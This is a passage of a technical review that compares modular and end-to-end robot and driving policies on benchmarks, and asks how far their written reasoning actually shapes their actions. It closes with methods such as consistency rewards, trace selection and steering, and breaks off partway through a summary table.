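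Fast ECoT's speedup makes its logs harder to interpret. The action at each step depends on the trace from the previous step, while the policy writes a new trace alongside the action. Suppose the robot sees at step 10 that the cup has fallen over and writes this down. Its action at step 10 still follows the text from step 9, which described the cup as upright. A log that matches each action with the text written at the same moment would therefore show the wrong text. Engineers can correct this by saving the exact text that each action used, but in the asynchronous version the age of that text varies from step to step.

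A policy could describe each action while carrying it out, without using the description. The description would not slow the movement if the robot had enough computing power to produce both at once. It could be accurate and useful to bystanders, but correcting it would not change what the robot does.

### Reasoning in vectors and movements

Some researchers use latent reasoning, in which the policy passes on its intermediate results as vectors instead of words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is too coarse for control. A step like "first complete subtask 1" covers many separate movements and does little to determine the next one.

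The policy built by Wu and colleagues generates a short series of vectors, called continuous thoughts, that it never turns into text. It compresses the thoughts into a standard form, expands them again and uses the result to generate movements. During training, a second copy of the network, whose parameters are a running average of the first copy's, has to predict the correct movement from the same compressed thoughts, the image and the instruction. Wu and colleagues call the thoughts shareable and verifiable because a different copy of the network can use them, but a person cannot read or check them.

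Wu and colleagues tested the policy on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task. Average success was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. The gains came mainly from changed positions (39.3%, up from 26.8%) and changed tasks (37.1%, up from 24.8%). More than a third of the overall gain came from one condition, moved objects in the Object suite, where success rose from 19.0% to 54.5%. They also report that subtask success on two real robots was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with π0.5. These comparisons show that the whole system performs well, but they don't show that vectors are better than words. Testing that would require training the same policy with each.

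*ACoT-VLA* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) uses movements as the intermediate step. A small network first proposes a rough path for the arm, and the main policy then refines it into the final action. A separate component extracts further hints about the movement as vectors. The system is built on π0.5 and reached a 98.5% success rate on LIBERO, compared with 96.9% for π0.5 alone. Both scores are so near the maximum that the benchmark can hardly separate the two systems.

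Engineers could draw the rough path over the camera image, letting a viewer see that the arm was about to reach for the wrong cup and stop it. The path would not show whether the policy had misread the label or misunderstood the instruction, and the additional vectors would remain unreadable. Zhong and colleagues conclude that guidance improves performance most when it resembles the movement, much as the test of trace fields found.

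### Explanations printed on request

Reasoning dropout seems to make the robot faster, because it can act without writing out its reasoning. A person who wants an explanation can switch the text on, but the text then explains less than it appears to.

If a robot running without written reasoning puts a knife in the wrong drawer, its owner can give the policy the saved camera image and have it write an explanation, such as that the upper drawer is for cutlery. The policy wrote this text after the arm moved, so the text did not produce the action. The owner could instead turn written reasoning on and have the robot repeat the task, but the policy would then choose its action from the image and the text rather than the image alone. Even with equal success rates, the two settings may produce different movements or fail in different situations.

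A trace written after the action could still contain useful evidence. If the policy acts on internal features that it learned by writing traces, a mistake in those features might appear in both the action and the later text. For example, a policy that mistook the upper drawer for the cutlery drawer might call it the cutlery drawer in its trace. This is plausible because pre-training policies to write traces clearly improved their later actions. The failure of co-training is a reason for doubt, because if Chen and colleagues are right about the separate parameters, a network can write sensible traces with one set and move the arm with another.

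Engineers could test this by collecting cases in which the robot went for the wrong object when running without written reasoning, then having the policy generate a trace for each case. If the policy mislabelled the same objects in its traces much more often than an unrelated vision model did, the traces would reveal something about this particular policy's errors. To show that the shared features caused those errors, the engineers would also have to alter the features inside the network and see whether the text and the movement changed together.

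In real-arm tests such as those on BridgeData V2, the policy avoided more collisions and wrong objects when it wrote out its reasoning first, so the text probably affected at least some of its actions. An investigator therefore needs to know whether written reasoning was turned on when the robot moved. The log has to record this at the time, because a trace generated later from the saved images could be the same in either case.

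## Task success of modular and end-to-end policies

A single network runs more slowly when it writes out its reasoning. Dividing a policy into readable parts might reduce task success as well as speed, because the part that moves the arm never receives information that the interface leaves out. It might also raise success, since engineers can train or replace each part separately and a planner can arrange old skills in a new order. Researchers have published many head-to-head comparisons, but the policies nearly always differed in other ways too.

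### The 2022 challenges

Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, compared the best modular and end-to-end entries in that year's Embodied AI challenges, contests set mainly in simulated homes. A typical modular entry had separate parts for mapping the rooms, choosing where to go next and avoiding obstacles.

| Challenge | Best end-to-end entry (% success) | Best modular entry (% success) |
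|---|---|---|
| Find a named type of object | 60 | 60 |
| Navigate by sight and sound | 73 | 78 |
| Follow a route described in words | 13.9 | 45.8 |
| Carry out a household instruction | 15.4 | 36.1 |
| Rearrange the objects in a room | 0.5 | 28.9 |

Modular and end-to-end entries did about equally well on short searches, but the modular ones were far ahead on longer tasks. Deitke and colleagues suggest that an end-to-end policy learning by trial and error has to explore exponentially more possibilities as the task gets longer. Each module in a modular policy could instead learn its own small job from direct supervision.

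The contests could not isolate that cause. On the three longer tasks, the best end-to-end entries ranked tenth, fourteenth and sixth, and the tenth-placed entry was a baseline. The strongest teams mostly chose modular designs, so part of the gap may reflect the teams' skill rather than their choice of design. The contests also predate today's large VLAs.

### The wrong instruction in LIBERO-PRO

Many of the recent comparisons in Li and colleagues' survey use two of LIBERO-PRO's alterations. According to *RoboAuto* (2026), one moves the relevant objects, and the other changes the goal and the instruction.

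On the changed tasks, *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0% for the VLAs OpenVLA and π0, and 1% for π0.5. CaP-Agent0, which writes a new program for each test scene, scored 16%. The paper's own system, also called ASPIRE, which writes one program per task and debugs it in advance, scored 67%.

Much of the VLAs' failure came from a flaw in the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDuo*, point out that LIBERO-PRO's released code takes the instruction from the task file's name, which stays the same when the task changes, so a policy could follow its instruction perfectly and score zero. With the matching instruction, their own trained copy of π0.5 succeeded in 11 to 61% of attempts, depending on the suite. *RageVLA* (2026) confirms the flaw and cites an independent test in which the matching instruction raised π0.5's success rate from 4% to 26%.

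The table shows task success averaged over the Object, Goal and Spatial suites. The figures with the matching instruction come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Lu and colleagues.

| Policy | Objects moved (%) | Task changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, original instruction | 25 | 1 |
| π0.5, matching instruction | 41 | 37 |
| CaP-Agent0 | 20 | 16 |
| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 4.6 | 77 | 67 |

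π0.5 also improved with moved objects, probably because of how each team trained its copy. The change in wording cannot explain that improvement, because the original instruction was still correct when objects were moved. With the right instruction, π0.5 beats one program-writing system and trails the other by at least 30 points.

### Practice before the test

ASPIRE had advantages over π0.5 that have little to do with readable code. For each altered task, its language model could run draft programs in 15 practice scenes, check camera images from before and after each step, get a score from the simulator and revise the code. Lu and colleagues then tested the final program in 50 other scenes. ASPIRE also had ready-made tools for finding objects and planning arm movements, while π0.5 had only its network and no practice on the altered tasks. Without the debugging tools and the search over alternative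 programs, ASPIRE's average fell from 72% to 14%, well below the 39% that π0.5 averaged with the matching instruction.

RHO is a closer match for π0.5 because its language model develops programs only on the original LIBERO tasks. *RHO* (2026) reports success in 45.0% of 3,000 attempts across the same three suites and both alterations. Wang and colleagues' π0.5 averaged 38.8% on those tasks, or 47.5% when its training also included LIBERO-90. So without practice on the altered tasks, readable programs and an end-to-end policy succeed about equally often.

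Results on the Long suite are similar. Lu and colleagues let ASPIRE collect lessons from LIBERO-90 and then write programs for the altered Long tasks without debugging them. The programs succeeded in 22.6% of attempts with moved objects and 38.3% with changed tasks. The copy of π0.5 that had trained on LIBERO-90 reached 13.6% and 49.8%, though it had also seen demonstrations of the original Long tasks. Without LIBERO-90 training, π0.5 reached 11.2% on the changed tasks. Some of the apparent weakness of end-to-end design may therefore be due to a shortage of varied training data.

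With practice and a newer language model, programs are far ahead on this benchmark. ASPIRE with Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 99% success over all 80 altered tasks. But success depends heavily on the model. On the Goal suite with moved objects, the same tools achieved 15% success with GPT-6 Luna and 99% with Opus 5.5, which cost about $18 per task in model fees.

Some systems also had information that a real robot would lack. In Pigey, a language model chooses at each step between π0.5 and hand-written grasping and placing tools. Li and colleagues report that this raised the success rate from 12.8% to 53.3% across six LIBERO-PRO conditions. But Wang and colleagues report that Pigey had access to the simulator's signal that the task was done.

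### Why programs cope with rearranged tasks

In a program, the object's name and its position are separate inputs. If the bowl has to go on the stove instead of the plate, the language model changes one word in a function call, the detector looks for the stove, and a motion planner computes a path to it. The grasping routine stays the same. An end-to-end policy must have learned how the new words and layout together affect the whole movement. *RHO* reports that when objects were moved, the end-to-end policy π0.5 succeeded every time with the barbecue sauce and 54% of the time with the butter, but almost never with most other items. The paper concludes that the policy had memorised a few positions.

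If this explanation is right, programs should lose their advantage when the test resembles the training data. Li and colleagues' survey contains several such cases:

| Test | Modular or program-writing policy (%) | End-to-end policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GemBench, familiar tasks with new placements | 68.7 | 94.3 |
| GemBench, long tasks | 17.4 | 0.3 |
| Standard LIBERO | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects moved | 76.0 | 42.3 |

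GemBench is a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Its two rows in the table compare a policy called 3D-LOTUS with an extended version that adds a language-model planner and an object recogniser. The extended version scored 26 points lower on familiar tasks, perhaps because the added parts could make mistakes of their own, but 17 points higher on long tasks. The developers also changed the motion policy, so these differences can't be attributed entirely to the planner.

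The LIBERO rows compare RAX, a program-writing system, with the best end-to-end policy reported in each setting. RAX learned by exploring practice scenes, including up to five with moved objects, while the end-to-end policies learned standard LIBERO from 50 demonstrations per task. Training on demonstrations does not always produce the higher success rate. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, a controller written by a coding agent succeeded in 97.2% of scenes, compared with 62.5% for a policy trained on 200 human demonstrations.

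### What gets lost in contact

Suppose a program commands an arm to lower a nut onto a peg, but the detector's estimate of the peg's position is two millimetres too far left. The nut jams on the rim. If the program works only with positions, it can't detect the jam or make the arm yield, and continuing to lower the nut makes the jam worse.

The best evidence that the interface causes such failures comes from FORCA, a program-writing system that Li and colleagues describe. Its developers removed only the force readings, keeping the language model, skills and instructions the same. With the readings, the programs opened a drawer and turned a door handle in all ten trials of each task. Without the readings, the programs opened the drawer in four trials and turned the handle in one. Another system, GenCHiP, let programs set how stiffly the arm resists contact. Together with better estimates of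 object position, this more than tripled performance on one set of contact-heavy subtasks. Both changes expanded the interface, but an engineer can still read a force limit or a stiffness setting.

End-to-end policies share some of this problem, because most of them also leave control of the force to separate motor controllers. According to Zhang and Deng, such a controller pushes harder the further the arm is from its target, whether the arm is blocked by a jammed nut or a person's hand. An end-to-end policy can at best learn from demonstrations which positions tend to work.

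Some contact failures come from the model rather than the interface. With Opus 4.6, ASPIRE succeeded in only 9% of trials at fitting a nut onto a peg. With Opus 5.5 and the same functions, it succeeded in all of them, so the functions were sufficient for the task. Cloth seems harder. Code that Gemini wrote to fold a dress with two real robot arms failed every time, though that test dates from 2025.

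Delay is a clearer drawback, at least when a language model keeps running while the robot works. One pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, according to Zhang and Deng. Li and colleagues cite a median of 845 seconds per LIBERO-PRO episode for CaP-X, the framework behind CaP-Agent0. The first figure is for a single prediction and the second for a whole attempt, but they explain why some simulated tests pause the simulation while the model runs. Developers can avoid most of the delay by finishing the program before the robot starts. On one task, RAX's language model took 17 minutes to generate the actions for its first successful attempt, and the finished program then took about six seconds.

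### Eight tasks on a real arm

Chen and colleagues' benchmark of ARCHITECT is useful because its modular and end-to-end policies controlled the same real arm. Each policy attempted each of eight tasks ten times. The table groups their successes by type of task.

| Policy | One object to move (30 attempts) | Two objects or clutter (20) | Drawer, cloth, hidden banana (30) | Total (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
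| Code as Policies | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| π0 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 22 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 8 | 0 | 29 |
| ARCHITECT, automatic corrections | 19 | 0 | 11 | 30 |
| ARCHITECT, human corrections | 25 | 15 | 25 | 65 |

With automatic corrections, ARCHITECT did no better overall than π0.5. It took a large lead only after an expert had corrected its earlier attempts, and π0.5 received no comparable help. The comparison therefore supports the claim that people can quickly improve a program by talking to it, but not that the program starts out better.

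The two designs failed on different tasks. π0.5 put a block in a basket ten times out of ten, compared with seven for the corrected programs, but it never closed the drawer, folded the cloth or uncovered the banana. Two of those tasks involve sustained contact, so the end-to-end policy should have had an advantage on them if programs were generally bad at such contact. ARCHITECT's programs could stop at a set contact force, as in the pasta-box correction, so their interface included some information about force. VLAs also sometimes chose the wrong method, such as gripping the lip of the drawer instead of pushing the drawer shut.

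### Programs that call a learned policy

If programs are good at rearranging steps and learned policies are good at familiar movements, combining them should help. Dalal (2025) argues for this combination in *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale*, with planning modules determining where the robot goes and learned policies controlling its local movement.

The clearest comparison comes from SO-101 Bench, another test in Li and colleagues' survey, in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol attempted the same 60 episodes in three ways. It succeeded in 21 when it commanded the gripper directly, 40 when it wrote code, and 51 when its code handed the grasps to a VLA. The VLA alone succeeded in 32. Direct control used different supporting software, so its result is less comparable, but the combination of code and VLA outperformed either one alone, which suggests that both contributed.

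Larger tests are less decisive. In Harness VLA, a language model calls a VLA and a set of ordinary motion routines. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports that this system averaged 82.4% success over eight LIBERO-PRO conditions with Claude Opus 4.7 as the planner. Its VLA alone reached 50.0%. But OpenRUA, a coding agent that calls no VLA, reached 87.0% on the same conditions. On standard LIBERO, a VLA scored 97.0%, slightly ahead of Harness VLA at 96.0%.

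Wang and colleagues' RoboDuo combines end-to-end policies with a short, readable program written by a language model. The program first lets one VLA attempt the whole task, and a trained checker then judges from the scene whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the program calls a second VLA with simple instructions, such as grasping the black bowl, and allows up to three tries at each. This raised π0.5's average success rate from 32.1% to 39.3% over eight LIBERO-PRO conditions, and the number of successes on a real robot from 11 to 16 out of 30. The original policy had neither the second network nor the extra tries, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the program's structure. RoboDuo hardly helped a weaker VLA, which rose from 5.0% to 5.7%, because the program can only rearrange skills the robot already has.

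When RoboDuo's first attempt succeeds, its log contains only one instruction and one verdict. Readable steps appear only after a failure, and they do not show how the VLA chose its movements. Giving a learned policy more of the task may improve the robot's movement, but it leaves less for a person to read.

### Language models in direct control

A general language model can also control the robot at every step, without handing over to a finished program or a trained policy. Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, choosing each position for the gripper to move to, succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes on RoboMME, a benchmark whose tasks depend on memory. The best trained policy on the benchmark's leaderboard succeeded in 60.8%. These success rates do not measure whether a person could follow the model's reasons for each movement.

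In Show-Harness, another system in the survey, the model chooses small movements and gripper commands from a fixed set, and ordinary software carries them out. On ten real tasks, Show-Harness succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 39% for π0.5 after further training on 164 demonstrations. An observer can read each command, much as with SayCan's named skills, but can't tell from the commands why the model chose them. The two systems also differ enormously in general knowledge, so the gap in success rates does not measure the value of readable commands.

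### Whether anyone measured readability

In these comparisons, researchers recorded success, partial progress, time, model fees and the number of corrections, but not how well people could understand the robot. They often called their programs interpretable, but usually another language model, rather than a person, inspected the code and logs.

One result in Li and colleagues' survey hints that orderly formats may lower task success. When RHO's developers varied the form of its programs on simulated arm tasks, programs spread over several files succeeded in 70% of attempts, single files in 64%, behaviour trees in 34% and state machines in 18%. Engineers often favour trees and state machines because these formats let them list every step and transition in advance. However, the developers used different language models for those two formats, so the gap may have little to do with format. They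 also did not ask whether people found any of the programs easier to follow.

People who can read a robot's code may not foresee what the robot will do. In one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, the robot has to put a book under a shelf that is too low for a gripper holding the book upright. A human demonstrator tilted the book and slid it in. The program written by Opus 5.5 knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it under, which worked in 68% of scenes. Lu and colleagues did not test whether people could predict this behavior by reading the program.

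## Methods that tie the text to the action, and their cost

When a driving model writes that it will slow down and then speeds up, engineers can respond in two ways. They can retrain the policy so that its text and actions agree more often, or leave the network unchanged and check its text or actions while it runs. Both approaches have raised agreement scores, but fewer studies have tested whether the text gained any influence over the movement.

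### A critic that grades every link

Foutter and colleagues turned their five consistency checks into a training reward. Training generates several million traces, so they built a small critic, Pinocchio, to imitate the judgments of the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

1. They collected 40,000 records, each with an image, a reasoning trace and a path. A quarter came from Gemini's annotations of human driving and a quarter from their own driving planner. In another quarter a program had swapped one part of the record with another record's, and in the rest Gemini had planted a contradiction.
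2. Gemini marked each of the five links in every record as consistent or inconsistent.
3. A vision-language model with four billion parameters learned to predict these verdicts. On 250 unseen records, its balanced accuracy ranged from 78% on whether the justification follows from the scene to 94% on whether the decision follows from the justification.
4. The planner then wrote 16 answers for each driving scene, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

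The score for each answer is

r = −ADE + (log P₁ + … + log P₅) + format

ADE, the average displacement error, is the mean distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's. Each P is the probability Pinocchio assigns to one link being consistent. The format term adds one point for a well-formed answer and subtracts ten for a malformed one.

Because of the logarithm, a single bad link lowers the score sharply. If Pinocchio gives all five links a probability of 0.9, they contribute about −0.5 in total. If one of them falls to 0.01, they contribute about −5.0. The difference equals the penalty for a path that is another 4.5 metres off on average.

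Foutter and colleagues trained on American roads, tested on about 20,000 German scenes, and used Gemini to judge consistency. They compared Pinocchio with four other rewards, starting from the same planner each time.

| What the reward favours | Path error (m) | All five checks passed (%) | Description fits image (%) | Path carries out justification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner before reinforcement learning | 6.117 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 43.2 |
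| Accurate path only | 4.169 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Answer resembles a reference answer | 4.282 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
| Trace makes the planner's own path more likely | 5.546 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 38.0 |
| Own trace supports the path better than swapped traces do | 4.196 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's verdicts | 4.324 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 71.1 |

Compared with training on the path alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points and made the path about 4% less accurate. On American roads, consistency rose from 47.4% to 64.8%, and path error rose from 3.745 to 3.858 metres.

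A simpler method achieved much of that gain. In the third row, a vision-language model with no special training scored each answer from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. This method came within four points of Pinocchio in Germany and within three in the United States, with slightly better paths. It also did better on whether the description fits the image, one of the checks on which Pinocchio was least accurate. Pinocchio's advantage is that it can grade a trace without a reference trace.

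Rewarding the path alone also raised consistency, from 27.7% to 43.4%, even though that reward did not depend on the text. A planner that copies human drivers more closely will more often brake in scenes where its text mentions braking, so the consistency score partly measures how well the planner drives.

### Painted hazards

To test how models respond to rare dangers, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add one hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a fallen cyclist, to each of 66 German scenes. Gemini then compared each model's text and path with that model's output for the original scene. The table shows how often each model earned full marks for naming the hazard, for changing its path sensibly, and for producing a text and path that fitted both the hazard and each other.

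| Model | Text (%) | Path (%) | Text and path together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Trained to resemble reference answers | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Trained on the path only | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

Foutter and colleagues describe the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, but the difference is between five successful scenes and three, which could easily be chance. All the models failed more than nine times out of ten, although none had trained on AI-generated images and the scoring gave no credit for partial success.

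The first two columns also suggest that the planner can still choose a path without relying on its text. With Pinocchio's training, the path earned full marks in 21 scenes and the text in only 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the path changed sensibly although the text had not properly identified the hazard, so the text did not explain the manoeuvre.

### Rewarding influence instead of agreement

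The swapped-trace reward comes closest to the interventions that researchers use to test faithfulness. It calculates how probable the planner's path is after the planner's own trace, repeats the calculation with five traces that imply a different manoeuvre, and rewards the planner for the difference. A planner that ignored its text would get no reward, because the path would be equally probable after every trace.

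This reward hardly changed the consistency score, which was 43.9% compared with 43.4% for path-only training. The reward may still have worked, because the text could have gained influence over the paths without raising the score. Testing this would require editing the finished planners' text and measuring how far the paths move. Foutter and colleagues report no such test for any of the six planners, including the one trained with Pinocchio.

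*Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, a student project by Wang, one of their co-authors, tried a related idea. It rewarded a driving planner according to how much its reasoning reduced path error. The average error was 6.10 metres, compared with 6.08 for a planner rewarded directly for accuracy and 6.33 before either kind of training. Training made only one pass over about a tenth of the data and barely changed the planner, so the similar results are weak evidence for or against the idea.

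Wang's follow-up checks are more informative. In 336 scenes where the planner produced a complete path both with and without reasoning, the average errors were 6.840 and 6.841 metres. The reasoning made up only about 5% of the text the model processed, and training had taught the model to name a manoeuvre rather than work out a path. A reward for useful reasoning has little to reinforce if the reasoning makes no difference. However, nearly equal average errors do not prove that the paths were the same, since reasoning could have helped in some scenes and hurt in others.

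Another of Wang's rewards failed because it relied on a small added network that had been trained only on cases without reasoning. The network was supposed to estimate how probable the human driver's path was, with and without the reasoning. Its predictions were about 6.5 metres off in cases without reasoning and 31 metres off in cases with it. The reward therefore measured how unfamiliar the input was to the network, and it penalised the planner for reasoning at all.

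### From Alpamayo R1 to Alpamayo 1.5

Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the influence of text on actions in NVIDIA's models. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward for reasoning quality, consistency between reasoning and action, and path quality. It reports that this training raised reasoning quality by 45%, as graded by a large language model, and consistency by 37%. Nguyen and colleagues treat the published R1 model as lacking this stage and Alpamayo 1.5 as having it.

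The measured difference between the two models depends on the sentence. Text about stopping for a pedestrian shortened Alpamayo 1.5's predicted path eight times as much as R1's, and text about a stationary car shortened it six times as much. The sentence about accelerating lengthened the paths by 8 and 5 centimetres, almost the same amount. If training had generally strengthened the link between text and path, all three sentences should have had a clearly larger effect on Alpamayo 1.5.

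The two models differ in their vision-language models, their training data and what they can do with language. According to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs*, the newer one can take navigation instructions and answer users' questions. A model that has learned to drive from typed instructions may respond more to text of any kind. NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 2 Super, which also went through reinforcement learning, but it has 34 billion parameters, so using it in the comparison would add a difference in size.

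A fair test would make the same edits to a model's reasoning text before and after reinforcement learning. Foutter and colleagues compared reasoning quality with driving in such a pair of Alpamayo models, but they did not edit the text.

### Keeping the reasoning that predicts the action

Another approach is to change the examples a policy learns from. In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, Ganai, Luo and colleagues complain that most training traces follow a fixed template, which makes a robot list every object on the table, relevant or not. Their method, R&B-EnCoRe, lets a model select the parts worth keeping.

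1. Existing models write up to seven kinds of text for each recorded movement, including a plan, the visible objects, the current subtask, the next movement and the reasons for them.
2. A program randomly drops some of these parts, and a policy trains on the varied traces in two directions. Sometimes it sees the scene and has to write the trace and then the action. At other times it sees the scene and the action and has to write a trace that fits.
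3. For every recorded movement, the model writes several candidate traces with the correct action in view.
4. The method gives each candidate a weight, picks one at random in proportion to the weights, and trains a new policy on the picks.

In the notation used for reasoning traces earlier, with o for the observation, z for the trace and a for the recorded action, the weight is

w(z) = p(z, a | o) / q(z | o, a)

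The numerator is the probability that the model, without being given the right action, writes this trace and then chooses that action. The denominator, q, is the probability that it writes the trace when given the action. Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two traces, whether or not it is given the action. It then chooses the right action 60% of the time after the first trace, "move left", and 20% of the time after the second, a list of everything on the table. The method will pick the first trace three times as often. Dividing by q lowers the weight of a trace that the model is likely to write only when given the action.

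On LIBERO-90, this selection cut the average output from 257 tokens to 129, and success rose slightly, from 78.6% with full traces to 79.5%. In a driving test that compared planned paths with recorded ones, the collision rate fell from 0.38% to 0.30%. The largest gain came in a navigation test for legged and wheeled robots, where the score rose from 19.6 to 39.4, with 100 meaning an exact match to an expert's route. On a real WidowX arm, the policy with selected traces succeeded in 80% of 117 attempts, compared with 63% with full traces and 53% for a policy trained without traces.

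In those attempts, the policy generated no text before the arm moved, so no text could have governed the movement. Training on the selected traces had still improved what the policy learned, as training on other traces has done. In separate trials with text generation turned on, the shorter traces cut the delay from more than five seconds per step to about three.

As in the earlier test of trace fields, descriptions of movement were more useful than reasons. On LIBERO-90, the method favoured short entries for the subtask and the next movement over the longer entries that explain them. The filter also let some irrelevant text through. When Ganai and colleagues added subjective remarks about the weather to the navigation dataset, about 37% of the selected traces still contained them, compared with 50% under random selection.

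Their main experiments did not replace the text to see whether the action would change with it, so a trace that predicts the action well could be an accurate summary of a choice the network makes from the image.

### Trying out ten attempts in simulation

*Do What You Say* leaves the trained policy as it is and checks its actions against its plan before the robot moves. The method, called SEAL, works like this for a robot that has just written that it needs to pick up the soup:

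1. The policy proposes ten different sequences of movements for this step.
2. A simulator plays out each of them. The policy chooses its movements one after another and needs to see the predicted result of each before it can choose the next.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, looks at the first image of the task and the predicted final image, and decides whether the soup is in the gripper.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

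This gives the plan an influence it may have lacked inside the network. Even if the policy mostly ignored the word "soup", the judge would reject attempts that ended with the cream cheese, so the word would still affect what the robot did. This follows from the design, but the experiments did not test it by substituting a different plan.

The text's influence on the action is limited by what the policy proposes. If each attempt has a one in five chance of fitting the plan, and the judge and simulator make no mistakes, the method will find one that fits within ten attempts 89% of the time. If the chance is one in fifty, this falls to 18%. If the policy always reaches for the cream cheese, even when the plan names another object, choosing among its attempts doesn't help.

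On ten familiar LIBERO tasks, SEAL succeeded in 94 to 97% of attempts, depending on the training data. When new instructions recombined skills the policy had learned, using ten candidates instead of one raised success by about 15 percentage points. With an unfamiliar camera angle and background, SEAL succeeded in only 45% of attempts, though still more than 17 points ahead of the next-best method.

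Ten candidates took 347 milliseconds, most of it spent waiting for the judge. This figure depends on having many copies of a simulator that matches the test world exactly, which was possible because the test world was also a simulation. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and errors in either could make a bad attempt look good. GPT-4o also sometimes misjudged fine contact between the gripper and an object.

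SEAL does not check whether the written plan is correct. In the familiar tasks the plans were always correct, so making the robot follow them could only help. If a plan named the wrong object, SEAL would reject the attempts that happened to pick up the right one.

### Correcting a sentence before it is finished

Karnik and colleagues instead try to make the text true. Their system, TRUST, is a separate model that reads the camera images and the words written so far, then estimates the chance that the finished trace will be correct.

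To train TRUST, the researchers had each policy write six traces for the same scene and kept the scenes where the traces contradicted one another. Claude Opus 5 labelled each trace as correct or incorrect. A trace counted as correct only if its claims fitted the images and the behaviour it proposed was appropriate. TRUST learned from almost 50,000 labelled traces for driving and about as many for the robot arm.

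While the policy writes, TRUST does nothing as long as its estimate stays above a threshold. Below it, TRUST takes the ten likeliest next tokens and multiplies the probability of each by

exp(β · (g − ḡ))

Here g is TRUST's estimate of the log-odds that the trace will end up correct if this token comes next, and ḡ is the average g over the ten tokens. β sets how strongly TRUST favors tokens with above-average log-odds. For driving, β is 15, so a token whose log-odds are 0.1 above the average becomes about 4.5 times as likely relative to an average one.

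In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 generated a written plan to nudge left around a stopped vehicle in its lane, but there was no such vehicle. With TRUST, the written plan was to stop for a real stop sign ahead.

On 730 unseen driving traces, TRUST raised the share that Opus 5 judged correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76% of the incorrect traces and made 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect. Karnik and colleagues also had the policy write four complete traces and used TRUST only to choose the best, which takes about the same time. This corrected only 46% of the incorrect traces, since it can't help when all four are wrong, but it made only 1.4% of the correct ones incorrect.

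TRUST can also flag incorrect traces without changing any text. It caught 86% of them, but roughly one in four of its warnings was a false alarm.

### What better text did for the driving

Karnik and colleagues tested the steered model in closed loop on 888 clips. They also report results for 300 hard clips, defined as those in which the unsteered car strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path.

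| Measure | Unsteered | Best of four traces | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance from recorded path, all clips (m) | 28.04 | 27.02 | 26.38 |
| Collisions, all clips (%) | 16.22 | 16.33 | 15.32 |
| Greatest distance from recorded path, hard clips (m) | 67.33 | 61.67 | 59.56 |
| Collisions, hard clips (%) | 15.33 | 15.33 | 10.67 |

The paper's headline result is a 30% fall in collisions on the hard clips, from 46 to 32. But Karnik and colleagues chose clips on which the unsteered car had done badly, and some of those runs would have gone better on a repeat by luck alone. The remaining 588 clips should show the opposite effect, and they do. The published averages imply that with TRUST, the greatest distance on those clips rose from about 8.0 to 9.5 metres and collisions rose from 98 to 104.

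Choosing the best of four traces was subject to the same selection effect but did not reduce collisions on the hard clips, so luck probably does not explain all of TRUST's gain. Over all 888 clips, TRUST brought the car significantly closer to the recorded path, by 5.9%, but the drop in collisions was too small to distinguish from chance.

These runs are also evidence that the text influences Alpamayo 1.5, because the driving changed when TRUST changed only the text. On the hard clips, statements about braking more than doubled, from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total slowing that followed them nearly tripled. The runs don't show how much of the benefit came from truer text and how much from more frequent mentions of braking. Inserting braking sentences at random moments would separate the two effects.

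TRUST increases Alpamayo 1.5's time per decision by about 81%, to 2.3 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 30 metres in that time.

### A robot arm with better text and the same success

TRUST improved DeepThinkVLA's text just as clearly. The share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of the next action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the success rate over 1,509 LIBERO-Plus episodes fell slightly, from 78.86% to 78.26%. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, about what one would expect from random disturbances to the arm. This fits the policy's weak response when Karnik and colleagues replaced its text.

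The text nonetheless matched the finger movements more often. The fingers moved as stated after 14.0% of the statements about grasping or releasing, up from 9.0%, and the opposite way after 10.4%, down from 14.9%. They moved about as often as before. The simplest explanation is that the text had become a better description of movements the arm would have made anyway. That could help a person watching the robot, but typing a correction would be as ineffective as before.

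### The methods side by side

The table separates evidence that the text changes the action from evidence that the text and the action agree. For R&B-EnCoRe, the performance figures compare selected traces with full ones.

| Method | What it ties together | Evidence | Task performance | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio, Foutter and colleagues | Scene, text and path | Agreement only | Path error up from 4.169 to 4.324 m | Five verdicts per trace in training, none while driving |
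| Reinforcement learning in Alpamayo 1.5, Nguyen and colleagues | Text and path | Influence, but the training may not be the cause | No matched comparison | In training only |
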